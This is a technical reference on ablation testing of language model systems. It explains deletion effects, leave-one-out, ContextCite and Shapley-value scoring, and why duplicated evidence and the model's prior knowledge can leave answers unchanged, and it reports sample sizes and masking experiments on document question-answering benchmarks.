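# Ablation tests of language model systems when the model may already know the answer

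## What an ablation test measures, and why an unchanged answer is ambiguous

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. It learns to do this by training on a very large body of text, which sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to an input. When a user asks a question, many systems built on language models search a collection of documents or the web and give the model the passages they find along with the question. Some systems also supply stored notes from earlier conversations, the results of software tools, or messages from other models. An answer can therefore come from these inputs or from what the model retained from training, and the wording of the answer usually doesn't show which.

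A developer who sees a wrong answer wants to find the passage that misled the model, and to stop paying to process passages that make no difference. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) traced answers back to individual parts of the input, then used the traces to shorten long inputs and to find text that an attacker had planted to hijack the answer. The planted text ranked as the most influential part more than 95% of the time. An auditor of a legal or medical product needs to know whether its advice comes from the current statute or guideline in the file, or from something the model learned in training. Publishers have money at stake, and *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) lists credit and payment to authors among the uses of source tracing.

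### Removing an input

In an ablation test, the tester removes one input unit (a sentence, a document, a stored memory, a tool result, another agent's message) and runs the system again with everything else held fixed. The change in the answer, or in its accuracy or probability, is the deletion effect of that unit. The tester doesn't need to see the model's weights, so the method also works on a black-box system, which outsiders can query but not inspect.

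Cohen-Wang and colleagues argue that if a passage led to an answer, removing the passage should substantially affect that answer. A large and repeatable deletion effect is good evidence that the passage mattered, but not perfect evidence, because a deletion can also change what the neighbouring sentences mean. In their example, a text says that John lives in Boston, that Charlie lives in New York, and that "he" sometimes visits San Francisco. Deleting the sentence about Charlie changes the referent of "he" from Charlie to John.

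A greater problem arises when a tester takes an unchanged answer as proof that the system did not use the passage. Some methods rely on this inference. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) discusses one of them, EVICT, which covers the part of a page that a model cites, asks the question again, and withholds the answer if it stays the same. EVICT's author lists duplicated evidence as a case where the check goes wrong.

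### One question, three sources

Worledge and colleagues use the question "What is the diameter of the moon?" as their running example. Suppose a system receives this question with three documents. Document A is an astronomy page that gives the figure as 3,475 kilometres, Document B is a school handout with the same figure, and Document C is an article on tides that never mentions it. The model also learned the figure in training, and it answers correctly.

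If we remove only A, the model can still take the figure from B or from its weights. If we remove only B, it can still use A or its weights. If we remove both, it still gets the answer from its weights. The model answers 3,475 kilometres in every run, so A and B have a deletion effect of zero, the same as the article on tides.

Such an answer is overdetermined, which means that two or more sources would each have produced it alone. Here there are three such sources. One is prior knowledge, which is what the model can produce from its weights without any supporting input. Document B counts as a copy of A for this test because it states the same fact, even if the wording differs.

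A line of logic makes the structure plain. Let $A$, $B$ and $W$ each equal 1 if document A, document B or the weights would be enough for the right answer, and 0 if not. In the simplest case the system answers correctly when at least one of them equals 1:

$$Y = A \lor B \lor W$$

Removing document A sets $A$ to 0, which changes $Y$ only if $B$ and $W$ are both already 0. Removing both documents changes $Y$ from 1 to $W$, a drop of $1 - W$, which is zero whenever the model knows the answer. The tester can control $A$ and $B$ but not $W$ because, as *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) points out, deleting a passage does not delete what the model learned. The formula ignores that real models misread passages and are distracted by irrelevant text, but it is enough to show what a tester can learn from each removal.

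| Situation | Remove A | Remove B | Remove A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model knows the fact; A and B both state it | Same answer | Same answer | Same answer |
| Model knows the fact; neither document states it | Same answer | Same answer | Same answer |
| Model does not know the fact; A and B both state it | Same answer | Same answer | Answer changes |
| Model does not know the fact; only A states it | Answer changes | Same answer | Answer changes |

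When the model already knows the fact, the test gives the same results whether both documents state it or neither does. When the model doesn't know the fact and both documents state it, a developer who removes one document at a time will see no change in the answer. If the developer concludes that neither document is needed and deletes both, the system loses the answer. Similarly, if two publishers were paid based on single deletions, each would receive nothing, even though the system needed at least one of their documents to answer.

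### Four readings of an unchanged answer

Often, the answer stays the same because the removed input was irrelevant. Search engines return many passages like the article on tides, and an ablation test correctly shows that they had no effect. But the answer can also stay the same for three other reasons.

An answer may stay the same because the input contains another copy of the fact. Yuan and colleagues give an example from a set of questions about long documents. One question asks for the highest share of voters who saw "more mudslinging than in past elections". The answer is 92%, and the official answer key points to a chart on page 7. The figure also appears in the text of page 7, in a second chart and in a sentence on page 34, so covering the first chart leaves three sources. They found that when the input contained copies, 41–56% of correct answers, depending on the model, survived when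 only the official location was covered but failed once every known location was covered.

An answer may stay the same after a passage is removed because the model already knew it. Trinh and colleagues illustrate this with software documentation. A passage correctly states that a command called df.append() works in version 1 of pandas, a library for handling tables of data. The passage supports the model's answer, but the model's weights may already hold this fact. In that case, removing the passage makes little difference, and the passage receives a low attribution score, which measures how much an input contributed. They distinguish whether the *text* of a passage contributes from whether the *knowledge* it carries does. When the weights hold the same knowledge, the model can answer without the text, but the answer still depends on the fact that the text states. A system that discards low-scoring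 passages may then discard the evidence a reader would need to check the answer.

The last possibility is that the test's measure misses the effect. Suppose that removing a document lowers the model's probability of answering "3,475 kilometres" from 99% to 60%. A tester who only marks the most likely answer as right or wrong will record no change. Measuring probabilities would detect the effect, but some black-box systems do not reveal them, and a probability can change for reasons unrelated to the answer's content. Worledge and colleagues propose comparing meanings instead. They would count a switch from "3,475 kilometers" to "3,475,000 meters" as no change, but a switch to "At least 3,000 kilometers" as a change, because the vaguer statement no longer implies the original. Trinh and colleagues also prefer to check whether the answer is correct, arguing that probabilities record only the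 model's confidence in particular words. The right measure depends on what the tester wants to detect, so a report of "no effect" is hard to interpret unless it names the measure used.

The readings can also be true at the same time. In the moon example, the copy and the prior knowledge both contribute to the answer, and finding one does not rule out the other.

### Three questions that one test cannot answer

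Much of the confusion comes from asking an ablation test for more than it can give. Yuan and colleagues separate three questions:

- **Is this input necessary?** The tester removes one unit and looks for a change.
- **Does the answer depend on the fact?** The tester removes the unit and all its copies together, an operation known as set removal.
- **Which source did the model draw on?** Neither kind of removal settles this. If A and B both state the fact, then removing A, B or both cannot reveal which of them the model read.

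On this scheme, ablating only document A in the moon example correctly shows that the document was unnecessary for the answer. It is a mistake to restate that result as "the answer does not depend on the documents" or "the model did not use A", because an input can be sufficient for an answer without being necessary to it.

Prior knowledge complicates the second question as well. If the model already knows that the moon's diameter is 3,475 kilometres, its answer stays the same after set removal. This shows only that the answer did not need the inputs to state the fact. It would be odd to conclude that the answer does not depend on the fact itself.

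Testing for sufficiency has the same problem in reverse. A right answer from a model given only document A doesn't show that A is enough, because a model that already knows the answer will also give it when it receives only the article on tides. For that reason, Trinh and colleagues subtract the model's accuracy with no documents before calling any passage sufficient.

### What caused an answer and what supports it

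"Attribution" can mean two different relations between a source and an answer, which Worledge and colleagues named corroborative and contributive, terms that later work has adopted. A corroborative attribution identifies a source that supports the answer by containing the same statement, a paraphrase of it, or something that implies it. A contributive attribution identifies a source that influenced the model's answer. Worledge and colleagues defined contributive attribution for training documents, by comparison with a model trained without the document in question. Cohen-Wang and colleagues applied the idea to the model's inputs, where the comparison takes much less computation because the tester only has to run the same model again on a shorter input.

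If two models give the same answer, the same documents support both answers, even if only one model received and read them. The documents' contribution to each answer, however, depends on the model and on what other information was available to it.

A passage can influence a statement without supporting it, or support it without having influenced it. Suppose that a company report states that revenue fell by 4% and the model writes that revenue rose by 4%. No passage supports that statement, so a search for corroboration may find nothing, while an ablation test can identify the sentence that the model misread. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use a similar case to explain why they study causes. In the moon example, if the model answered from its weights, Document A contributed nothing to the answer. It is still a good citation because a reader who opens it will find the figure there, so a zero deletion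 effect is not a reason to remove it. An auditor should look for support to check whether an answer is true and for causes to find out where it came from.

### Why "it would have happened anyway" is not an acquittal

Lawyers and philosophers worked on this problem long before it came up with language models. To decide whether an act caused a harm, a court usually asks whether the harm would have occurred but for the act. Similarly, a single ablation checks whether the model would have given the same answer without a document. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, this but-for test is by far the dominant explicit test in Anglo-American criminal law and the law of torts. Yet courts do not apply it when two culpable people each do enough to bring about the harm alone. Each could truthfully say that the harm would have happened anyway, so the test would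 clear them both, but the law holds both liable.

In the standard example from philosophy, lightning strikes a forest just as an arsonist drops a match, and either would have been enough to burn it down. Neither passes the but-for test. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) instead looks for dependence under a contingency. Had the lightning not struck, the fire would have depended on the match, and vice versa, so both count as causes. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) uses a modified version of the same definition, under which the lightning and the match form one joint cause and each bears a responsibility of one half. Under either definition, failing the but-for test does not rule out a causal role for the lightning or the match. *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models* (2013) gives the general rule that counterfactual dependence is "not necessary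 for actual causation", although it is sufficient.

The joint cause corresponds to removing the documents as a set, and the contingency corresponds to removing document B before testing A. A tester cannot arrange the contingency in which the model never learned the fact.

An unchanged answer doesn't show whether the model used the document. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) describes two assassins who aim at a dictator. The first shoots and kills him, and the second, seeing her pull the trigger, doesn't fire. The dictator would still die if either assassin were removed, but only the first caused his death. The philosopher David Lewis distinguished them by the intermediate events, since the bullet came from the first assassin's gun. Someone testing a black-box system can't observe the intermediate events. Deleting document A can leave the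 answer unchanged whether the model took the answer from A or from prior knowledge. The model may also have combined the two, in which case the question of which source it used may have no clear answer. Lewis thought that cases in which both processes run to completion yield no clear judgements.

His later theory, from 2000, relies on altering a cause instead of removing it. Suppose a major and a sergeant shout "Advance!" at the same moment, and the soldiers, who obey the senior officer, advance. If either man had stayed silent, they would still have advanced. If the major had given a different order, they would have done something else, while a different order from the sergeant would have made no difference. The counterpart for language models is the substitution test, in which the tester replaces a fact in the inputs with a false variant and checks whether the answer changes to match. This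 test can reveal an influence that deletion misses, but a model that was answering from its weights may use the document only because it now conflicts with what the model learned in training.

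## Running an ablation without access to the weights

In an ablation test, careless preparation can make the answers differ for reasons unrelated to the removed document, and a coarse measure or a small sample can miss a real effect.

### Preparing the two inputs

The tester first divides the input into units. Whole documents work for assessing a publisher's claim for payment, while sentences work for a developer trying to find the line that misled the model. Smaller units take more runs and are harder to remove cleanly. Suppose document A reads: "The Moon is Earth's only natural satellite. Its diameter is 3,475 kilometres." Deleting the first sentence leaves "its" with nothing to refer to. If the model then doesn't use the second sentence, the first gets a high score for a fact that only the second contains. Deleting column labels or definitions causes the same problem, since a table cell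 reading "3,475" means little without the heading "diameter (km)".

Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that their scores predicted the effects of removals less well when the units were single words rather than sentences, perhaps because words depend more strongly on one another. A tester can reduce such dependence by replacing pronouns with names in both inputs before the test, or by removing whole paragraphs.

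Everything else should stay the same, including the instructions, the model version and the settings that control randomness. If the system searches for documents, the tester should save the results and supply them directly, because a new search may return another page in place of the one removed.

The order of the documents should stay fixed too. In *MaxShapley*, Patel, Zhou and Fanti (2025) had a small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, score how well documents supported an answer. On 30 questions with two relevant documents each, the scores' agreement with human labels was 0.12 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the relevant documents came first than when the order was random. In *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations*, Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues (2026) saw no preference for early documents when three open models answered questions from ten short passages.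 They suspect their inputs were too short to show the effect.

Next, the tester chooses what to put in place of the removed text. Cohen-Wang and colleagues put nothing there and join the remaining text. This resembles the input the model would have received if the search had missed the document, but it shortens the input and moves every later document forward. A placeholder such as "[document removed]" preserves the numbering but reveals that something is missing, which may make the model more cautious. Unrelated text of equal length keeps the other documents in position but may distract the model.

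It isn't obvious which of these is best. Randl and colleagues compared four replacements for words while explaining the behaviour of two document-search models. Depending on the replacement, the measured faithfulness of the explanations ranged from 0.41 to 0.50 for one model and from 0.61 to 0.73 for the other. Their method needs access to a model's internals, so their result is only indirect evidence about prompts, but it's a good reason to repeat an important test with a second replacement.

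### Three ways to score ten documents

Let $U(I)$ be the outcome when the system receives only the documents in the set $I$. The outcome could be the probability of the original answer, or 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

**Leave-one-out** scores each document by its deletion effect. If $D$ is the full set of documents, the score of document $i$ is

$$s_i = U(D) - U(D \setminus \{i\})$$

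Testing ten documents by removing one at a time takes 11 calls to the model, including one with every document present. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) measures $U$ as the logarithm of the probability of the original answer. It combines several shortcuts to reduce the computation needed for long inputs, by more than 300-fold in some settings. Reusing the model's intermediate calculations saves about half, and substituting a smaller model of the same family can save much more, but neither shortcut helps much with a closed model.

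One of their shortcuts does work on a black-box system. The tester removes whole paragraphs first, keeps the few with the highest scores, and tests sentences only within those. For ten paragraphs of ten sentences each, testing every sentence takes 101 calls, while testing the paragraphs and then the sentences of the best two takes 32. This assumes that a paragraph's effect is close to the sum of its sentences' effects. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between the two on HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from more than one document. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) analyses mathematically how many calls are enough to approximate all the leave-one-out scores at once if the model's behaviour is sufficiently stable.

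**ContextCite**, the method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, removes many units at a time and works out afterwards which removals mattered:

1. Run the system on the full input and save the answer.
2. For each document, flip a fair coin to decide whether to keep it. Repeat this 32 times to get 32 reduced inputs, each missing about half of the documents.
3. For each reduced input, find the probability $p$ that the model would give the saved answer.
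4. Fit a linear formula that predicts these probabilities from which documents were present, and use its weights as the scores.

For ten documents the formula is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} \approx b + w_1v_1 + w_2v_2 + \dots + w_{10}v_{10}$$

where $v_i$ is 1 if the input contained document $i$ and 0 if not. The left side is the log-odds of the answer. Unlike a probability, it has no upper or lower limit, which makes it easier to fit with a straight line. A probability of 99% becomes 4.6 and one of 60% becomes 0.4. The fitting procedure, called LASSO, minimises the squared prediction errors plus a penalty proportional to $|w_1| + \dots + |w_{10}|$, which sets the weights of unimportant documents to exactly zero. The fitted formula is a sparse linear surrogate, a simple stand-in for the model in which only a few inputs count.

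ContextCite relies on sparsity to keep the number of ablations low. If an answer depends on $k$ out of $d$ sources, the number required grows roughly with $k \log d$, so irrelevant text adds few ablations. In one ContextCite example, 32 ablations were enough for an input of 98 sentences, where leave-one-out would take 99 calls. For ten documents, however, leave-one-out takes 11 calls and ContextCite takes 33, including the call for the original answer.

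The two methods also measure slightly different things. Leave-one-out measures a document's effect when all the others are present, while ContextCite measures its typical effect when about half of them are missing. ContextCite's linear formula can fit badly, especially when several sources contain the same information. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest setting aside a few ablations and checking whether the summed weights rank their outcomes correctly.

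**Shapley values** come from game theory, where they divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants. Imagine adding the documents one at a time in random order and recording how much each one raises $U$ when it arrives. A document's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *TokenShapley*, write it as an average over subsets, which for $m$ documents gives

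$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=0}^{m-1}\;\frac{1}{\binom{m-1}{k}}\sum_{\substack{I \subseteq D\setminus\{i\}\\ |I|=k}}\big[U(I\cup\{i\})-U(I)\big]$$

Suppose a model needs two documents to answer where a film's director was born, one naming the director and the other giving her birthplace. Removing either document loses the answer, so leave-one-out gives each a score of 1, for a total of 2, even though there was only one correct answer. Shapley values instead average each document's contribution over every order in which the documents can be added. The document added second gets the credit, and each is second in half of the orders, so each scores one half. In general, Shapley values add up to the difference between the outcome with all the documents and the outcome with none, which makes them attractive for dividing payments.

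The disadvantage is that the formula requires a run for every subset. Ten documents have $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ subsets, and each additional document doubles the number. Testers therefore often use KernelSHAP, which estimates the values by fitting a weighted linear formula to a sample of subsets. Randl and colleagues allow ten calls per document, or 100 for ten documents. They compared their estimates with exact values on sets of five documents, which have only 32 subsets, so the error for ten documents may be different. Averaging many fits to the same runs brought the estimates significantly closer to the exact values than a single KernelSHAP fit did.

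Some methods with "Shapley" in their name don't work on closed models. Xiao and colleagues avoid the exponential computation by comparing the model's internal representations of words, which a black-box tester can't see.

These methods are hard to rank in general. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that ContextCite identified more influential sources than KernelSHAP, especially with few ablations. But Randl and colleagues found that KernelSHAP-type methods did much better than ContextCite when each word of the answer was scored separately.

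### When the interface returns only text

ContextCite, AttriBoT and the method of Randl and colleagues all use token probabilities, the probabilities that the model assigns to each word or word fragment. With these, the tester can remove a document and calculate the probability of the original answer without it, instead of generating a new answer for each reduced input.

Scoring a sentence while holding the earlier ones fixed is precise, but it can miss the sentence's dependence on a document. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a response that reads "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." If the tester holds the first sentence fixed while scoring the second, the model can work out the age from the first, so the age seems not to depend on the document that gave the year of birth. Generating a new answer without that document would avoid this problem.

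Many interfaces return only text, and some return probabilities only for words the model has generated, not for an answer the tester supplies. The three scoring formulas still work, because $U$ can be any number the tester can obtain.

The simplest substitute is an exact match. The tester standardizes capitalization and punctuation, then gives the answer a 1 if it matches the original answer or the correct one. This works well for names, dates and quantities, but it is unreliable for longer answers because it treats a change of wording as a change of content.

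A tester who cannot see an answer's probability can roughly estimate it by running the same input many times and counting how often the answer appears. The runs must allow some randomness. In the earlier example, removing a document lowered the probability of "3,475 kilometres" from 99% to 60%. With 20 runs of each input, the tester should see the answer about 20 times with the document and about 12 times without it. The second estimate has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so the fall is easy to detect, but its exact size is uncertain. Using these frequencies in ContextCite also requires a small correction, such as adding 0.5 to both the number of runs that gave the answer and the number that didn't, because an answer that appears 20 times out of 20 has infinite log-odds.

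| Method | Calls for ten documents | With 20 answers per input |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 11 | 220 |
| ContextCite, 32 ablations | 33 | 660 |
| Shapley values, sampled | 100 | 2,000 |
| Shapley values, exact | 1,024 | 20,480 |

For long answers, the tester can ask a second language model to judge whether the new answer is correct, or whether it still makes the same claim. A judge can recognise a paraphrase, but it also makes errors. Patel and colleagues report that a judge gave average scores of 0.3 and 1.0 over ten runs to two answers that human readers would consider equivalent. The scores hardly varied when they gave the judge identical inputs, so repeating the judgement would not have revealed the error. A tester can look for this kind of error by giving the judge several paraphrases of one answer and comparing the scores. If these vary as widely as the scores in the experiment,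 the judge is too unreliable for that experiment.

### How well text-only methods do

The strongest results for scoring documents with little compute come from methods that skip most of the reruns, and so lose most of the causal evidence. Patel and colleagues split an answer into its main points and ask a model how well each document supports each point. They then calculate Shapley values from these scores by arithmetic. On MuSiQUE, a set of two-step questions with six candidate documents each, the top-ranked documents had an overlap of 0.88 with those that human annotators had marked as relevant, where 1 is perfect agreement. The method used 5.4% of the text processing that exact Shapley values required, and KernelSHAP needed 15 times as much as their method for similar quality. These are good results for finding supporting documents, but the system never runs with a document missing, so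 a high score doesn't show that the document affected the answer.

In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) train a separate network, ESCI, on a model's prompts and responses to learn which prompt sentences tend to go with which response sentences. Training takes 20,000 queries to the model, after which ESCI can score new prompts without querying the model again. They compare ESCI with a text-only version of LIME, an older method that ContextCite builds on. LIME fits a linear formula to random ablations and used up to 1,000 queries per prompt in this comparison. At that maximum, ESCI needs fewer queries in total after 20 prompts.

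They did run ablations to check the scores. They asked models to write short biographies from lists of facts, then picked a sentence from each biography. They ran the model once with only the facts that a method had selected, and once with only the remaining facts. If the selection is right, the content of the chosen sentence should reappear in the first run but not the second. They scored this in two ways that need only text. One uses a small classifier to judge whether the new biography logically implies the sentence, and the other measures how similar in meaning the biography's closest sentence is. The table gives the first run's score minus the second's for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model.

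| How the facts were selected | Difference by implication | Difference by similarity |
|---|---|---|
| At random | −0.244 | −0.107 |
| By asking Llama itself | 0.066 | −0.099 |
| ESCI | 0.108 | 0.023 |
| Text-only LIME | 0.131 | 0.301 |

A random selection scores well below zero, probably because it tends to contain only a few facts, so removing them leaves most of the list in place. Compared with this baseline, all three methods did better than chance on the first measure. A version of LIME that used token probabilities scored 0.149 on the same measure, only slightly more than the text-only version, so the lack of probabilities made little difference here.

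The choice of outcome mattered more. Llama's explanation of its own answers looks useful when measured by implication but barely better than chance when measured by similarity, while LIME's lead over ESCI grows from 0.023 to 0.278. The ranking also changed with another model. Gemma 2 9B's explanation of its own answers scored 0.289 by implication, ahead of LIME (0.250) and ESCI (0.228). A result from a single text-based measure may reflect a property of that measure.

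The output often still implied the chosen sentence even without the facts that LIME had selected, with an implication score of 0.529 for Llama. Rezaee and colleagues attributed this to the models' ability to produce plausible text from memory, despite instructions to use only the supplied facts.

### Two controls

A model can give different answers to the same input. Most systems choose words partly at random, and many vary slightly even when the tester turns this randomness off. The tester should therefore run the full input at least twice for each question and count how often the answer changes. Without this count, the tester can't tell whether a change after a deletion is unusual. It's best to alternate between the full and reduced inputs, because the provider may update the model during the experiment.

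Patel and colleagues had a similar problem. Even with randomness turned off, several methods gave small scores to irrelevant documents, so they set all scores below 0.05 to zero for every method except their own. A tester who repeats each run can base the cut-off on the observed noise instead of picking a round number.

Removing a document also shortens the input and moves the rest of the text. To measure this effect, the tester instead removes an unrelated passage of about the same length from a similar position, such as the article on tides in the moon example. Suppose that across 200 questions the answer changes in 6% of cases when the tester reruns the full input, 10% when the tester removes an unrelated passage, and 22% when the tester removes the document under test. Random variation would then account for about 6 points, the shorter input for another 4, and the document's content for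 the remaining 12. The three effects may not add up exactly, but reporting the full 22% would overstate the document's effect.

The unrelated passage may also distract the model and lower its accuracy, which would make the document under test look more important than it is. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that a small model answered questions more accurately when they cut the input down to the most relevant sentences. Using several unrelated passages for each question makes it less likely that one odd passage will skew the result.

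### How many questions are enough

Suppose that a system answers 90% of questions correctly with a document and 80% without it. A tester wants an 80% chance of detecting this fall, known as 80% power, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. If each condition uses different questions, the number required in each is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.9\times0.1+0.8\times0.2)}{(0.9-0.8)^2} = \frac{7.84\times0.25}{0.01} = 196$$

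The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The test needs 392 questions in all. With only 50 per condition, it would miss the fall about 70% of the time, and a tester might wrongly conclude that the document made no difference.

An ablation test doesn't need different questions, because the tester can ask each question both with and without the document. The result then depends only on the questions whose outcome changes. Let $b$ be the share that go from right to wrong when the document is removed, and $c$ the share that go from wrong to right. The fall in accuracy is $b - c$, and the number of questions needed is approximately

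$$n = \frac{7.84\,\big[b+c-(b-c)^2\big]}{(b-c)^2}$$

If removing the document never corrects a wrong answer, then $b = 0.10$ and $c = 0$, and about 71 questions are enough. An exact test, which is safer when so few answers change, needs 78. If 15% of the answers go from right to wrong and 5% go from wrong to right, 149 questions are needed. If the two answers to a question were as unrelated as answers to two different questions, $b$ would be 0.18 and $c$ would be 0.08, and the formula would give 196 again. Pairing helps most when the system is consistent, because random changes raise $b$ and $c$ together, which increases the sample needed without increasing the fall.

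Averaging several runs of each question reduces this noise, but it doesn't replace a larger set of questions. Running 20 questions ten times each gives 200 pairs of answers that still cover only 20 questions, and the effect on other questions may be quite different.

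## Finding and removing copies of the same evidence

Suppose a grader marks a system's written answer out of 14, and the system can read three documents. The answer scores 14 if the system has at least one of them and 0 if it has none. Leave-one-out gives each document 14 − 14 = 0. The Shapley value gives each 14/3, or about 4.67, because the first document added raises the score from 0 to 14, the other two add nothing, and each document comes first in a third of the possible orders.

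Two of the rules behind Shapley values are enough to determine that figure. The shares must add up to the whole, and participants with the same role must get equal shares. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) calls these rules efficiency and symmetry.

The three zeros correctly tell the tester that any one document can go. They don't tell her whether a second can go too, and they add up to 0 although the documents together are worth 14. The figure of 4.67 is a sensible way to divide a payment, but it doesn't predict the result of any removal. Taking out one or two documents costs nothing, and taking out all three costs 14. It doesn't reveal that the documents are copies either, since very different arrangements give the same value:

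| How the documents work | Leave-one-out, each | Shapley value, each |
|---|---|---|
| Any one is enough for 14 | 0 | 4.67 |
| Each adds a third of the marks | 4.67 | 4.67 |
| The system needs all three | 14 | 4.67 |

A tester who computes both scores can tell these cases apart. A Shapley value well above the leave-one-out score suggests that some inputs can stand in for others, but it doesn't show which ones. Finding them by brute force means removing inputs in groups, and ten documents already make 45 pairs and 120 triples, so it takes less work to look for the copies first.

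### How often documents repeat a fact

Yuan and colleagues measured how common copies are in two question sets used to test document-reading systems. For each question, they listed the facts needed to answer it, such as the numerator and denominator of a ratio. They then searched the document for every region that establishes one of these facts by itself. A strict copy states the same value for the same thing, outside the location given in the official answer key. "About a third" is only a loose copy of "33%", and two regions that establish a fact only in combination don't count.

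The first set, MMLongBench-Doc, has 1,082 questions about 135 long PDF files. Yuan and colleagues used 60 questions to settle their procedure and another 160 for the main estimate. Of the 154 that depended on facts at particular locations, 30 had a strict copy (19.5%, 95% confidence interval 14% to 26%). The second set, MMDocRAG, pairs each question with 15 candidate passages and images. In 28.1% of the 196 usable questions, a candidate outside the official evidence by itself contained a required fact.

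Claude, a language model, made all these annotations following a written protocol, so the human check is important. Two reviewers independently re-annotated 60 questions without seeing Claude's labels. They confirmed all 15 of the positive labels they checked for MMLongBench-Doc and 13 of 15 for MMDocRAG. But in each set, both reviewers found copies in 2 of the 15 questions that Claude had labelled free of them. Correcting for these misses raises the estimates to 30–33% and 34–36%. This correction is uncertain because 2 misses in 15 are compatible with a true miss rate between 4% and 38%. The 60 preliminary questions gave a rate of 43%, but Yuan and colleagues can't rule out that they labelled those more generously. Overall, the evidence supports only a rough estimate of between a fifth and a third.

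Copies are much more common in some types of document than in others. Across both MMLongBench-Doc samples, 14 of 26 questions about financial reports had a strict copy, but only 1 of 24 questions about tutorials and workshops did. Of the 30 questions with copies in the main sample, 16 had one in a different medium, usually a sentence that restates a value from a chart. A tool that looks for duplicated text would miss these copies.

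Copies also distort scores that involve no ablation. If pages 7 and 34 both contain the required fact but the answer key lists only page 7, a search tool that returns page 34 gets no credit. On 46 questions with a copy on another page, a standard keyword search ranked a page from the answer key first for 19.6% of questions, but it ranked a page with the required fact first for 43.5%. Crediting equivalent evidence reversed 11% of the pairwise rankings among 65 of the stronger systems on MMDocRAG.

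### Covering one location, then every location

For the masking experiment, Yuan and colleagues chose 56 facts with a copy on another page and 98 control facts whose key number or phrase appeared only in the official location. They gave each model six pages, always including the copy if there was one, and asked the question several times, first with nothing covered, then with the official location covered, then with every known instance of the fact covered. As a check, they also asked it with random lines of the same total area covered. Three models read images of the pages with grey boxes over the covered lines. The fourth, Qwen3-4B, read plain text with a marker in place of those lines.

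The table includes only questions that a model answered correctly with nothing covered. The last column gives the share of answers that stayed correct when only the official location was covered but not when every instance was covered.

| Model | Answers with a copy | Survive, official location covered | Survive, all instances covered | Survive the first, fail the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86.2% | 31.0% | 55.2% |
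| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 76.9% | 30.8% | 46.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 93.8% | 53.1% | 40.6% |
| Qwen3-4B (text) | 25 | 76.0% | 20.0% | 56.0% |

These last figures are the 41–56% given at the start of this reference. Covering random lines changed only 4–10% of answers, so damage to the page doesn't explain them. For Qwen3-4B, covering only the copies gave the same 76% survival as covering only the official location.

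The samples are small. For Qwen2.5-VL, the 55% is 16 of 29 answers, with a confidence interval from 37% to 75%. The facts were also a selected set, and only about half of the inputs came from the main test sample. On that half alone, the effect was 40–55%, based on 10 to 14 answers per model.

The error rate on ordinary questions should be lower than 41–56%, because the experiment guaranteed that a copy was present. When the keyword search returned five pages, it found both the official page and a copy for half of the questions that had a copy on another page. If a fifth of questions have copies and half of those bring both into the input, a single removal would mislead the tester on roughly 4–6% of correct answers. Using the rate for financial reports instead gives 11–15%. Both estimates assume that models answer questions with and without copies equally well.

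ContextCite, which removes about half of the input at a time, detects copies but divides the credit among them. Yuan and colleagues ran it with Qwen3-4B and 128 ablations. A block of text containing the official evidence scored 32.8 on average when it was the only source, but 10.1 when there was a copy. All the instances together then scored 30.6, nearly as much as the single source. The official block's average rank fell from 2.7 to 13.0, so a tester who inspects only the top five blocks could easily miss it. Individual rankings were unstable, with a correlation of only 0.46 between runs of 64 and 128 ablations, but the averages show the same splitting as the three-document example.

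Test sets built by masking can leave out questions whose evidence has copies, so a method that does well on them may still fail on repeated facts. DocAttriBench masks parts of a page one at a time to find the evidence it counts as correct, then filters out ambiguous cases. Of the questions Yuan and colleagues had annotated, it kept 68% of those whose evidence had no copies and 37% of those whose evidence did. They didn't have the filtering records, so the cause of the difference is uncertain.

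### How much survival does prior knowledge explain?

GPT-6.1 Sol still gave more than half of its answers when every known instance of the evidence was covered, and the smaller models still gave 20–31% of theirs. To test whether the models could answer from memory, Yuan and colleagues also asked each question with no document. InternVL3 got none right, Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-4B got 0.6%, and GPT-6.1 Sol got 8.9%.

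Prior knowledge explains almost none of the surviving answers from the three small models. Yuan and colleagues read the nine surviving answers from Qwen2.5-VL and found that in most cases the value was still visible in a logo, chart or picture, or a long title was repeated elsewhere. In one case the automatic scorer had accepted 6.31 as a match for 6.29.

GPT-6.1 Sol knew more, but the knowledge detected in these runs can account for at most three of its 17 surviving answers. Without a document, it answered only four of the 32 questions with copies. The reported percentages imply that it failed one of those four when every instance was covered, perhaps because the instructions for that run told it to use only the document.

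The control questions suggest that the no-document runs missed some of the model's prior knowledge. Of GPT-6.1 Sol's 75 correct control answers, 25 stayed correct when the only known source was covered. The model had answered 6 of these with no document. Yuan and colleagues read the other 19 and found the fact still present or inferable in 14, but attributed 5 to the model recalling the published source. Prior knowledge therefore explains 11 of the 25, and the no-document runs detected only 6. In those runs, the model received only the question and was invited to reply "Not answerable". Many questions refer to a report without naming it, and the model may have identified the report from the uncovered pages.

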